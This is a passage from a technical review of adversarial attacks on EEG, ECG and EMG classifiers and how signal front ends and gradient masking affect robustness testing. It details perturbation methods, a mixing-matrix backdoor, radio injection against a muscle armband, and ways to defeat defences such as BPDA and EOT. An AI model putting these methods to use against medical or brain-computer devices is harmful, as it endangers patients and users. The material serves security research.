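The same perturbed recordings changed only 1% to 3% of the predictions of networks that take EEG directly. When Yu and colleagues mixed in a perturbation computed against those networks, keeping the distortion of the EEG the same, the figure rose to between 11% and 64%. The first perturbations had less effect because they targeted a different representation. We can therefore infer little from a result in one feature space about the robustness of a classifier that uses another, even if the perturbation is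 converted back into a recording.

Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, perturbed only the features. They turned EEG into spectrogram images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, applied FGSM to the images, and did not convert the altered images back to EEG. Four seconds of their 22-channel motor-imagery EEG contain 22,000 samples, while an image holds 150,528 numbers, so the images that such recordings can produce have at most 15% as many degrees of freedom as arbitrary images.

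The paper's own small network scored 88.21% on clean images and 73.02% after an attack of unstated strength. Three established EEG networks fell below 7%, from only 25% to 48% on clean images. For perturbation budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the paper reports that the small network's accuracy was at least 99.94%, higher than on clean images.

The accuracy reported for a budget of 0.5 cannot be the network's true robust accuracy. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. The network must then give every image the same label, which is right at most 25% of the time with four equally common classes. Chowdhury and Hossain attribute the reported accuracies to the spectrograms, consistent training and averaging over several networks. The accuracies more likely come from networks trained on FGSM images, since one of the paper's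 figures refers to a "Robust Model". FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a network trained on the resulting images can learn to predict the label from the perturbation. Chowdhury and Hossain list PGD as one of their attacks but give no results for it.

### When to test in feature space

Some attackers act directly on the features. Travers and colleagues describe services in which a phone or computer runs the front end and sends the result to a server for classification. A user with a modified client, or someone who intercepts the traffic, can then send any spectrogram, including an inconsistent one. The jamming module that Zhang and Wu imagined would sit at a similar point in a brain-computer interface. In these cases, bounding the perturbation in the features models the attacker correctly, and the server needs to check for features that no signal could produce.

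Koerich and colleagues give speed as another reason to perturb the features, because a waveform has many more values than its mel spectrogram. The time saved is modest for an STFT, whose backward pass is fast, but it matters when a front end is slow or nobody has written a backward pass for it.

Feature-space tests can also support a guarantee for the whole pipeline. Suppose that every recording within ε of the original has features within r of the original's. If the classifier gives the same output everywhere within r, no perturbation of size ε can change the pipeline's output. But a failure somewhere within r doesn't prove that the pipeline is vulnerable, because there may be no recording that produces those features.

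This route suits formal verification, in which software proves that no adversarial input exists inside a given region. Verification tools handle an ordinary network more easily than a front end that divides by a standard deviation computed from the input, which is why the CERN researchers relied on attacks instead. It is hard to find an r that is both correct and small enough to be useful. For the collimator's normalisation, r would have to exceed 0.26 to cover the sharp peak described above, although the noise never exceeds 0.12. With a logarithm that is steep near its floor, r can become so large that no useful classifier would pass verification.

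## What have attacks on EEG, ECG and EMG classifiers shown?

Attacks using small perturbations have succeeded against almost every EEG, ECG and EMG classifier researchers have tried. But most of these attacks change the signal after the band-pass filter and normalisation, so they don't test whether those stages offer any protection. In a few, the perturbation passes through a notch filter, a spatial filter or a spectrogram, and in one it enters at the sensor as radio interference.

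### Smooth perturbations for ECG

PGD leaves marks on an ECG trace that doctors can see. It uses only the sign of each sample's gradient, so most samples of the perturbation end up at one end of the budget, +ε or −ε. The perturbation then has flat stretches joined by vertical jumps of up to 2ε, which look like square waves that a heart doesn't produce.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, avoided the jumps by building smoothness into the optimisation. (A journal version followed in 2020.) Their target was a convolutional network that had won a public competition in 2017. It sorts single-lead recordings, the kind a smartwatch makes, into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise, and its test accuracy was 0.88. Instead of adjusting the perturbation directly, they adjusted a free waveform θ:

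$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta * K(s_i, \sigma_i)$$

The asterisk means convolution, and K is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of weights s samples long with standard deviation σ. Each sample of the perturbation is therefore a weighted average of nearby values of θ. The five kernels are 5 to 19 samples long. Because they are symmetric, the backward pass smooths the gradient with the same kernels before PGD takes its next step on θ. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation would be simpler but could remove whatever had fooled the network.

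The budget limited θ to between −10 and 10, in the recordings' own units. Each kernel's weights are positive and add up to one, so the smoothed perturbation stays within the same limit. Smoothing reduces the largest possible jump in θ, from −10 to 10, to a step of at most about 3.3 between neighbouring samples.

After the attack, the network gave a different diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, the attack had to produce "normal", the mistake most likely to leave a patient untreated. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged that an average of 246.5 pairs showed the same class. In another test, they tried to pick out the altered recording in each of 100 pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% of the time for the smoothed version.

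Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, penalised roughness instead of ruling it out. They measured the smoothness of a perturbation δ by the variance of its steps:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

A square wave and a sine wave with the same peak have the same max norm, but if each repeats every 60 samples, this measure scores the square wave about 24 times higher. It can miss slow changes, since a constant offset and a straight ramp of any steepness both score zero. Chen and colleagues also kept the altered recording at zero mean and unit variance so that the classifier's normalisation would not undo the attack.

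Using this measure, they caused a network that detects irregular heart rhythms to give a diagnosis of their choice 99.9% of the time. Their attack minimised the roughness of the perturbation but set no limit on its amplitude, so a difficult recording could receive a larger change. The success rate therefore does not show that their attack is stronger than the one by Han and colleagues.

Both of these attacks alter a stored recording, after the ECG device has filtered it. Chen and colleagues also designed an attack on live signals, where the perturbation must pass through the device's filters. They applied a Fourier transform to the candidate waveform, set everything below 0.05 Hz and at the mains frequency to zero, and transformed it back. ECG devices usually remove these frequencies, so this step kept the perturbation from relying on them. They also averaged the loss over random time shifts,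 a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), because an attacker can't know exactly when a recording begins.

This attack succeeded 99.64% of the time when Chen and colleagues applied two common ECG filters and tested it on recordings they had not used to make the perturbation. They simulated the attack because they did not have the equipment to inject a signal into a real device.

### EEG attacks that begin after preprocessing

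In 2019, Zhang and Wu placed their attack on EEG classifiers between the preprocessing and the classifier, an approach that later EEG work followed. They tested three CNNs on three tasks: a P300 task with six flashing images, detecting the brain's response to seeing that a computer has made an error, and motor imagery, in which people imagine moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue.

The attack was a single FGSM step. FGSM normally requires the correct label, which a live attacker wouldn't have, so the attack used the model's own prediction instead. It changed each sample of the normalised signal by at most 0.1 for the first two tasks and 0.05 for motor imagery. The P300 preprocessing divides by 10, so 0.1 corresponds to 1 µV if the recordings are in microvolts. The signal-to-perturbation ratio was about 20 dB for the first two tasks and 25.5 dB for motor imagery.

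With separate networks for each person, the attacks lowered accuracy from 82–84% to 19–20% on the P300 task, from 71–77% to 24–35% on the error task, and from 53–75% to 16–26% on motor imagery. Random noise of the same amplitude lowered it by about 3 percentage points at most.

An attacker who perturbs the signal after preprocessing has several advantages. The perturbation can contain frequencies that the band-pass filter would have removed. It can't affect the normalisation, because the software has already computed the signal's mean and scale. The recording has also been cut into trials, so the attacker knows where each one starts.

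How much the filter would have mattered probably depends on the network. Zhang and Wu found that perturbations for EEGNet, a small CNN with about 1,000 parameters, had most of their energy between 3 and 5 Hz, well inside the filter's 1–40 Hz pass band. Perturbations for another network, ShallowCNN, were spread almost evenly over time and frequency. If their power were spread evenly up to 128 Hz, the highest frequency in this signal, the filter would remove about 70% of it. An attacker who included the filter in the gradient calculation could avoid that loss.

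In one experiment, Zhang and Wu did pass the gradient through fixed stages. They used CSP filters to reduce 22 channels of motor-imagery EEG to 8, converted the result to spectrograms with an STFT, and gave those to a CNN. They computed perturbations on the original 22 channels, again with a budget of 0.05. Average accuracy over nine people fell from 74% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while random noice left it at 72%. The accuracy of the CNNs without these stages had fallen to 16–26% at the same budget, so CSP and the STFT gave no visible protection.

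A single step was enough in Zhang and Wu's attack, although single steps did badly through the log-mel front end of Prinz and Flexer's music classifier. This may be because Zhang and Wu's front end had no logarithm, as they don't mention one. However, their attack began after the band-pass filter and the normalisation.

They also tested whether averaging would help, since many P300 systems average several responses to the same image. EEGNet classified averages of ten responses with 96% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 25% when they perturbed the ten responses separately before averaging them, and to 4% when they perturbed the average itself.

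Attacks made with less information were weaker but often still effective. In the gray-box case, EEGNet's accuracy on the P300 task fell to 28% when the substitute network was DeepCNN. It fell only to 68% when the substitute was ShallowCNN, which fits the difference in the perturbations' frequencies. In the hardest setting, the attacker had only one or two people's recordings and could run them through the target network. EEGNet's accuracy on the P300 task still fell from 76% to 40% when the attacker happened to choose the same type of network as the target.

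### One perturbation for every trial

Zhang and Wu's perturbations, like any computed from a complete trial, come too late for a live attack. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, therefore looked for a universal perturbation. They kept the same point of attack, tasks and networks, and used gradient descent to find the single v that minimised the average log probability of the correct class:

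$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log p_y(x+v)\big], \qquad \lVert v\rVert_\infty \le 0.2$$

The budget was at least double Zhang and Wu's, and SPRs ranged from about 14 to 23 dB. On the P300 task, accuracy fell from about 81% to between 17% and 20%. Only one flash in six showed the target image, so a classifier that always reports a target is right about 17% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, fell to about 50%, as it would for a classifier that gives every trial the same answer. Zhang and Wu's perturbation had turned most correct answers into wrong ones, whereas this one in effect made the classifiers give the same answer every time, which would still make a speller or wheelchair useless.

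Liu and colleagues also tried adding the same waveform to every electrode, roughly as a distant transmitter might. This attack was much weaker. EEGNet's accuracy on the P300 task fell to 47% instead of 17%, and ShallowCNN's accuracy on motor imagery stayed at 74%. A common average reference would have removed this perturbation completely, but the preprocessing they describe doesn't include one.

They then added the perturbations made for the CNNs to the input of older pipelines, which apply a spatial filter before the classifier. On motor imagery, with a perturbation limit of 0.2, the accuracy of a pipeline of CSP and logistic regression fell from 58% to between 26% and 30%. Random noise with the same limit lowered it to 27%. This fits how log-variance features behave, since any added waveform can raise them if the filter's output had low variance. At a limit of 0.05, noise had almost no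 effect (57%), while the perturbations lowered accuracy to between 42% and 52%.

With xDAWN filters, the perturbations lowered accuracy on the P300 task from 73% to between 30% and 57%, depending on which CNN was used to generate them, but lowered accuracy on the error task only from 67% to about 63%. Noise had no effect on P300 accuracy.

### Changing the spatial filter itself

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, imagined an attacker who tampers with the signal-processing software. This attacker adds no waveform. A square matrix W remixes the channels at every instant, so a trial X becomes WX. They found W by gradient descent on:

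$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\big[-L(f(WX),y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(WX,X)\big]$$

The second term is the mean squared difference between the altered and original trials, which keeps W close to the identity matrix. A binary search is used to find the largest α that still reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance, with no fixed budget for the perturbation.

The change to the signal is (W − I)X, a mixture of the voltages already present. The gradient through covariance features has the same form, so this mixing changes those features efficiently. A band-pass filter that treats all channels alike does not undo the mixing. The filter combines samples over time while W combines channels, so the order in which they are applied does not affect the result. Normalising each channel separately would rescale the mixture, but an attacker who knew the scales could compensate.

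On motor imagery, EEGNet's balanced accuracy fell from 66% to 25%, and that of CSP with logistic regression fell from 60% to 25%. Accuracy on the two-class tasks fell to about 50%. The search targets these accuracies, so the amount of distortion needed to reach them is more informative. Meng and colleagues describe that distortion as barely visible in the traces, spectrograms and scalp maps, but they don't report an SPR for comparison with other attacks. Random mixing matrices mostly had little effect, though CSP's accuracy dropped to 53%, and Meng and colleagues did not match the distortion of the random matrices to that of the optimised ones.

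The attacker needs no timing information, because the filter is the same at every instant. The filter also transferred well between networks. One made for ShallowCNN lowered EEGNet's motor-imagery accuracy to 26%, almost as much as a filter made for EEGNet did.

A second attack uses the mixing matrix W as a secret key. The attacker applies a random W to 5% of the training trials and labels them all with one chosen class, so the classifier learns to associate that mixture with that class. When Meng and colleagues tested on people outside the training set, applying the same W made the classifier output the chosen class in 90% to nearly 100% of trials. Accuracy on normal trials barely changed. The attack needs no gradients, but it requires access to both the training data and the device.

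### Seizure detectors

Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, tested four complete seizure detectors on recordings from three public collections not used to train them. They simulated faults such as poor electrode contact, mains hum and missing channels in the recordings before each detector's own preprocessing. Their FGSM attack instead perturbs the preprocessed windows that the network takes as input. One version of the attack hides seizures and another creates false alarms. The perturbation budget for each channel was 1%, 5% or 10% of that channel's standard deviation, which gives an SPR of 40, 26 or 20 dB.

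At 5%, the hiding attack lowered the F1 score of SeizureTransformer, a large network that won a 2025 competition, from 0.62 to about 0.06. F1 combines the share of seizures detected with the share of alarms that are real. A version of EEGNet went from detecting 58% of seizures to 2%. The false-alarm attack made SeizureTransformer raise up to 14.5 times as many false alarms. For seizures that SeizureTransformer still detected under the hiding attack, the median delay rose from 9 seconds to as much as 71 seconds.

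The front ends of the four detectors differ, so FGSM does not test the same thing in each. SeizureTransformer normalises and filters the recording first, and the attack skips both steps. EEGNet reads four-second windows that start one second apart, so most samples appear in four windows. The attack treats each window separately, so its changes can conflict, as with the collimator's overlapping windows. EventNet has no preprocessing, so it is the only one where the attack alters the recording itself. Its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.51 at 5% and to 0.28 at 10%, which is the best evidence here of what an altered recording can do.

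One of the simulated faults also suggests a cruder way to attack through a front end. Mohammadi and Zarei added slow noise below 1 Hz, with a peak of 200 µV, to imitate an electrode with poor contact. SeizureTransformer's detection rate fell from 57% to 6%. The detector divides each channel by its standard deviation before it filters out slow signals. The noise inflates the standard deviation, so the EEG that remains after filtering is too small. If the EEG has variance σ_s² and the noise has variance σ_n², the EEG shrinks by a factor of:

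$$g = \Big(1 + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_s^2}\Big)^{-1/2}$$

In a sample of twelve recordings, the median g was 0.27, which implies noise with about 13 times the power of the EEG (an SPR of −11 dB). This is a large perturbation, but the attack needs no knowledge of the network, and a nurse would see only a quiet monitor. Mohammadi and Zarei recommend filtering before normalising, which would remove much of the weakness.

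### Private classifiers built on public encoders

Developers increasingly start from an EEG encoder, a large network that others have trained on many recordings and released. They add a small classifier on top (linear probing) or continue training the whole network (fine-tuning), and keep the result private. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) asked whether someone could attack such a private model using only the public encoder and a few labelled trials.

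The encoder turns a trial into a list of features but does not assign it to a class, so the attacker has no classification loss to differentiate. Cong and colleagues built one from 20 labelled trials per class. They rescaled the encoder's features so that directions in which trials of the same class vary a lot would not dominate. The average for each class c then served as its prototype, p_c. For a trial with features z and correct class y, the loss is:

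$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,p_y)}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(z,\,p_c)}}$$

Raising this loss makes the trial look less like its own class and more like the others. The attack takes one FGSM step, with a budget of 0.1, on the filtered and normalised signal. The signals have unit variance, so this budget gives an SPR of 20 dB.

Across three general-purpose encoders and three tasks, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points for classifiers trained by linear probing and 14 for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so gradients computed on the public copy are less accurate for it. The drops varied widely. One fine-tuned seizure classifier lost only 4 points, from 82% to 77%, while a four-class motor-imagery classifier trained by linear probing fell from 54% to 2%.

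The 2% result is possible only because the attacker uses the correct label of every trial. In practice, the attacker would have to guess the label, as Zhang and Wu did by using the model's prediction. The attack also needs the complete trial before it can compute anything, so it has the timing problem that universal perturbations avoid.

The need for labelled trials is less of an obstacle. Cong and colleagues repeated the motor-imagery test with labelled trials from one person in a different dataset, recorded with different equipment. They used 74 trials per class this time, and accuracy still fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

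### Attacks on EEG identification

Tapal and Bagley's attacker has even less access, learning only whether an EEG login system accepts a recording. The attacker changes trials that the software has already band-pass filtered, so the changes pass through the covariance and matrix-logarithm stages but not the filter. The attacker gets 1,000 attempts and tries to keep the changes small, but their size has no fixed limit.

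Besides the trial-and-error attacker, they tested two neural networks that generate perturbations. One, a generative adversarial network (GAN), trains a differentiable imitation of the login system on enrolment recordings and passes gradients through the imitation.

Attack success depended heavily on what people did while the system recorded them, and systems that used imagined movements were the hardest to fool. Against the simplest classifier, the trial-and-error attacker succeeded 0% of the time on one dataset and 5% on the other. The GAN averaged 11% on the second dataset, but it never succeeded against ten of the 20 people and succeeded between 14% and 62% of the time against six others.

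Changing the classifier could reverse the ranking of the attackers. On responses to rapidly flashed images, trial and error beat both generating networks against the simplest classifier. Against a linear support vector machine, however, the generating networks succeeded 19% to 20% of the time and trial and error about 1%. A system that resists one black-box attacker may therefore be vulnerable to another. None of these attackers used the gradient of the real pipeline.

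The systems based on resting EEG, which failed even without an attack, also accepted an average of 46% of unmodified trials recorded from other people as they imagined movement or viewed flashed images. An intruder would need only a recording made with the same electrodes.

### Radio interference against a muscle sensor

*Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks* (Xie, 2025) describes the only attack in this group that enters at the sensor. It targets the Myo armband, which records muscle activity at eight electrodes 200 times a second. Software cuts the signal into windows of 52 samples, about a quarter of a second, and applies a wavelet transform, which shows frequency content over time much as an STFT does. A CNN then classifies the result as one of seven gestures.

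The attacker broadcasts a 433 MHz radio wave whose strength follows the perturbation δ(t). The armband's unshielded wiring picks it up, and the amplifier does the rest. Real amplifiers respond slightly to the square of their input, and squaring the radio wave gives:

$$\big[A\,(1+m\,\delta)\cos(2\pi f_c t)\big]^2 = \frac{A^2}{2}\big(1 + 2m\,\delta + m^2\delta^2\big) + \text{terms near } 2f_c$$

The armband can't register frequencies near 2f_c, so only a constant, a copy of δ and a small distortion remain. The copy grows in proportion to A², and so to the transmitter's power.

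Xie averages the network's gradient over time at each frequency, so that the attacker doesn't have to synchronise with the gesture, and also averages it over the eight channels. The perturbation becomes a steady mixture of tones that the attacker can broadcast continuously. PGD can change each value by at most 8/255. This optimisation seems to take place in feature space, since the gradient has one entry for each channel, frequency and time. Xie then uses an inverse STFT to obtain a waveform, although the features come from a wavelet transform. This mismatch probably weakens the attack.

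An attack from a 1-milliwatt transmitter 1 metre away reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 58.3%. Random noise reduced it to 75.2%, and a fixed interfering signal from an earlier radio attack on EEG reduced it to 71.2%. The classifier output the attacker's chosen gesture 25% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86.4% at 3 metres and 93.8% at 5 metres.

Xie reports these figures as measurements with a real transmitter and armband, but the paper contradicts itself on important points. It gives the perturbation size as 1–10% of the EMG amplitude in most places, but as 10–50% in one. The reported SPR of 10 to 20 dB corresponds to 10–32%, which supports the larger range. The paper also says the method needs 1 to 5 watts, at least a hundred times the power used in the experiments.

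The paper also gives inconsistent frequency bands for the perturbation: 50–150 Hz in the abstract and 50–100 Hz in the background section. The armband takes 200 samples a second, so it cannot represent frequencies above 100 Hz. Without a filter to block them, higher frequencies would alias to lower ones, so a 150 Hz tone would look like a 50 Hz tone. The attacker computes the perturbation from windows sampled at the same rate, so the perturbation could not have contained frequencies above 100 Hz either.

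Some of the results are hard to believe. Raising the power from 1 to about 3 milliwatts should roughly triple the injected voltage, but the reported accuracy at 1 metre is 58.3% at both power levels. The paper also gives a p-value of 0.152 for the effect of random noise, which would mean that a drop of more than 22 points could easily be chance, even though the standard deviations are below 2 points. Radio waves can plausibly disturb an unshielded armband, but these numbers need independent measurement before anyone relies on them.

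### What an attacker would need

The next table compares where each attack enters, which fixed stages it passes through, and what the attacker must have beforehand.

| Study | Where the change enters | Fixed stages it passes through | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Stored ECG | None | The network and the recording |
| Chen and colleagues, live version | Simulated live ECG | Device filters | The network and similar recordings |
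| Zhang and Wu | After filtering and normalisation | None, or CSP and STFT in one test | The complete trial; the network, or a substitute |
| Liu and colleagues | After filtering and normalisation | None, or CSP or xDAWN in transfer tests | The network or a substitute, and training trials |
| Meng and colleagues | Inside the signal processing | None, CSP or xDAWN | Control of the software, and training trials |
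| Mohammadi and Zarei, FGSM | After each detector's preprocessing | None | The network and the complete window |
| Cong and colleagues | After filtering and normalisation | None | The public encoder, labelled trials, and the complete trial with its label |
| Tapal and Bagley | After band-pass filtering | Covariance and matrix logarithm | Any compatible recording, and the system's answers |
| Xie | At the sensor, by radio | Amplifier, sampling and wavelet transform | The network, a sample recording, and a transmitter nearby |

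None of these attacks on EEG computes a gradient back through a normalisation and a band-pass filter to the electrode voltages. Both stages are differentiable, and the CERN researchers computed gradients through a normalisation in front of their collimator classifier, so EEG researchers have probably omitted this step more from habit than because it is difficult.

The easiest attacker to picture with access to the digital signal is someone who already handles it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist who alters patients' ECGs to deceive an insurer's automatic checks. The cardiologist has the complete recording and plenty of time. Substituting a sick patient's ECG would be simpler, but heartbeats are distinctive enough that the insurer could detect the swap by comparing the file with the patient's earlier recordings. A small perturbation preserves the patient's own heartbeat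 pattern.

To attack a live brain-computer interface, an attacker must break into the device or its connection. With that access, the attacker could often do damage more simply, for example by replacing the classifier's output, though a perturbation is harder to notice. The perturbation must also be ready before the trial begins, so the realistic EEG attacks are universal perturbations and altered filters.

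Whether the attacker needs recordings of the victim seems to depend on whether the classifier was trained for one person or for many. Liu and colleagues and Meng and colleagues trained classifiers on a group of people, made the perturbation or filter from the same group's data, and tested on someone outside the group. The attacks still worked, and the universal perturbation cut accuracy on the P300 task from about 68% to 18%. In the P300 speller, by contrast, each patient had a personal classifier, and a template made for one patient hardly worked on another, so the perturbation evidently has to fit the classifier more than the brain. If a product shipped with one classifier for all its users, an attacker would therefore not need to record any of them, while personal calibration makes the attack harder.

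## How can a robust front end be told from an attack that failed?

An attack on a pipeline can fail because no adversarial recording exists within the perturbation budget, or because one exists and the attack failed to find it. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Front ends make the two hard to tell apart because they often contain stages that engineers wrote without needing to differentiate them.

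An attack can miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking, which leaves the attacker with useless gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference, all supposed to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They identified three causes of masking, and a signal-processing front end can contain all of them.

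### Three ways to lose the gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. Quantisation is the clearest example, because its output is flat between jumps, and an eigendecomposition with two nearly equal eigenvalues is another. The problem is harder to spot in peak picking, which keeps only the strongest few components of a spectrum. The gradient is correct for the selected peaks, but it doesn't reflect that a slightly larger change would swap one peak for another.

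*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines the same operation inside a neural network. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The loss jumped between plateaus when the input changed by less than 0.1%, so each gradient applied only to the plateau where it was computed. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradients at 20,000 random points around the current input. The defence had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0% when combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Attacking it with the averaged gradients reduced that to 0.16%.

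Random gradients come from stages that draw new random numbers on every run, such as a band-pass filter with random cutoffs. The gradient from one run is computed through a filter that the next run will not use.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. A front end that reconstructs a signal iteratively, as the Griffin-Lim algorithm does, may repeat the same operations a hundred times, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the repetitions. If each repetition scales some component of the gradient by 0.9, a hundred of them scale it by about 0.00003, and if each scales it by 1.1, the total factor is about 14,000. Even if PGD discards the gradient's overall size, the fastest-growing components determine its direction.

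Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through such loops by having the attacker search over a different variable. If g is the iterative stage, they look for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker sets x = h(z) and adjusts z, and no longer needs a gradient through the loop. Skipping the loop in the backward pass can also work. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences, cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, and its creators thought differentiating through the cleaning was impractical. Athalye and colleagues skipped the cleaning in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% its creators had reported.

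The problem has returned with newer defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing that includes a tool to automate it, describes defences that purify inputs with a diffusion model, which removes noise over many steps. Attack software had computed incorrect gradients through those steps, and a later tool, DiffBreak, computed them correctly.

### A quantiser with a step of 0.1

Suppose a front end rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 0.1, giving features z₁ and z₂. The classifier computes s = z₁ − z₂ and outputs A if s is above 0.05 and B otherwise. The recording (0.37, 0.23) is rounded to (0.4, 0.2), so s is 0.2 and the output is A. The attacker may change each sample of the recording by up to 0.04.

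Rounding has a slope of zero at both samples, so the gradient is (0, 0) and PGD never moves. The tester records the classifier as robust, however many steps PGD runs. A random starting point helps a little, because each sample has a one in four chance of starting beyond the edge it needs to cross, and both do so one time in sixteen. If twenty samples had to cross together to produce the wrong answer, the chance would be about one in a trillion.

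Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the rounding in the forward pass but gives it a slope of 1 in the backward pass. It can also help with clamps. Here it makes the gradient of s (1, −1), so the attacker lowers the first sample and raises the second. With steps of 0.015, the recording moves first to (0.355, 0.245), which still rounds to (0.4, 0.2), and then to (0.34, 0.26), which rounds to (0.3, 0.3). A perturbation of only 0.03 has then brought s to 0 and made the answer B. The first step did not change the output, so an attack that rejects steps that don't raise the loss would have stopped there.

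If the recording had been (0.40, 0.20), no change of 0.04 could have moved either sample over an edge, and the classifier would actually have been robust. Plain PGD gives the same result for both recordings. A quantiser can offer some protection when its step is large compared with the budget, but the steps in a 16-bit audio file are far smaller than most budgets, so its rounding offers practically none.

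Much the same thing happened with SABRE, a defence that processes inputs before a trained classifier. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) covers four versions of SABRE, the second of which rounds its inputs. Its creators had tried to make the rounding function differentiable, but an error gave each flat step of its rising staircase a slight downward slope. Although the slope was slight, its sign sent every PGD step the wrong way. When Carlini used the identity function in the backward pass and set the rounding to multiples of 0.1, the attack succeeded every time.

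SABRE was meant to round images of handwritten digits to 0 or 1, and with that setting the same attack succeeded on only 21% of them. Much of that protection was probably real, because most pixels in these images are close to black or white and would have to change by almost 0.5 to round differently, while the attack could change them by at most 0.3. The third version rounded to eight levels with a gradient of exactly zero, and appeared to be 90% accurate under attack on small colour photographs. Carlini removed the rounding while computing the perturbations and restored it for the final test, which reduced the accuracy to 0%.

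### When the identity can replace a stage

If a stage g roughly preserves its input, so that g(x) ≈ x, the identity is a natural substitute. The attacker then uses the classifier's gradient at the output of the stage as if it were the gradient at the input:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

This suits fine quantisers and gentle denoisers, and Athalye and colleagues used it against JPEG compression. The substitute should be used only in the backward pass. When they also used it in the forward pass, the attack was optimising against a different pipeline, so it failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

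The substitute gradient has to point in a direction that raises the real loss, but it doesn't have to be accurate. For a filter, whether the identity meets this requirement depends on the delay. At frequencies where the delay is less than a quarter of a cycle, a step along the identity's gradient raises the loss. Where the delay is between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle, the step lowers the loss. A band-pass filter with a delay of 50 milliseconds shifts a 10 Hz brain rhythm by half a cycle, so the identity would push that rhythm in exactly the wrong direction. The exact backward pass is the same filter run backwards in time, which takes no more computation.

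Fourier transforms, spatial filters and the common average reference all have exact derivatives, so there is no reason to approximate those derivatives with the identity. For a Fourier transform, the identity is meaningless because it would treat the gradient for the tenth frequency bin as the gradient for the tenth sample. A spatial filter that turns 64 channels into 16 outputs has no identity to use, because the numbers of inputs and outputs differ. Even when they match, the first output may have little to do with the first electrode. The identity works better for the common average reference, where it never points against the true gradient, although part of each step is a change that the subtraction removes.

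Some stages need a substitute tailored to them. Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The attack using ramps cut this to 30%, below the about 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

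Poorly approximated gradients can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) as a defence that applies randomly selected image operations, such as JPEG compression, denoising and changes to the Fourier transform, in random order. Its creators tested it with BPDA. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that BPDA approximated the gradients of many of these operations poorly and that the original evaluation had been too optimistic. It recommends building such defences only from differentiable operations, so that others can test the defences properly.

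BPDA can also hide a usable gradient. The first version of SABRE was differentiable, but its original evaluation replaced the backward pass with the identity. When Carlini removed that substitution, accuracy on the handwritten digits fell below 5%. Increasing the attack from 7 steps to 100 reduced it to 0%. The mistake is easy to make. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes AdverTorch, a software library in which one line of code replaces the backward pass of any stage.

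### Random front ends

If the front end draws a random transformation t from a distribution T, the attacker wants a perturbation that works on average over the draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

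A single draw of the gradient misleads because its random part can be larger than the average the attacker wants. Suppose that at one sample the gradient averages 1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation is Gaussian, one draw has the right sign 58% of the time, the mean of 25 draws 84% of the time, and the mean of 100 draws 98% of the time.

One of the nine defences randomly switches off parts of the network. Its creators had tested it with only a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Another defence resizes and pads each image at random. Its creators reduced its accuracy to 32.8% with an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizings, and thought an attack over many more would be computationally impossible. EOT can work without covering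 them all because it draws new ones at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0%.

Averaging over several draws at each step is not always necessary. PGD takes many small steps, and if each step uses a new draw, the steps together average over the randomness. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* found that most defences of this kind have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD.

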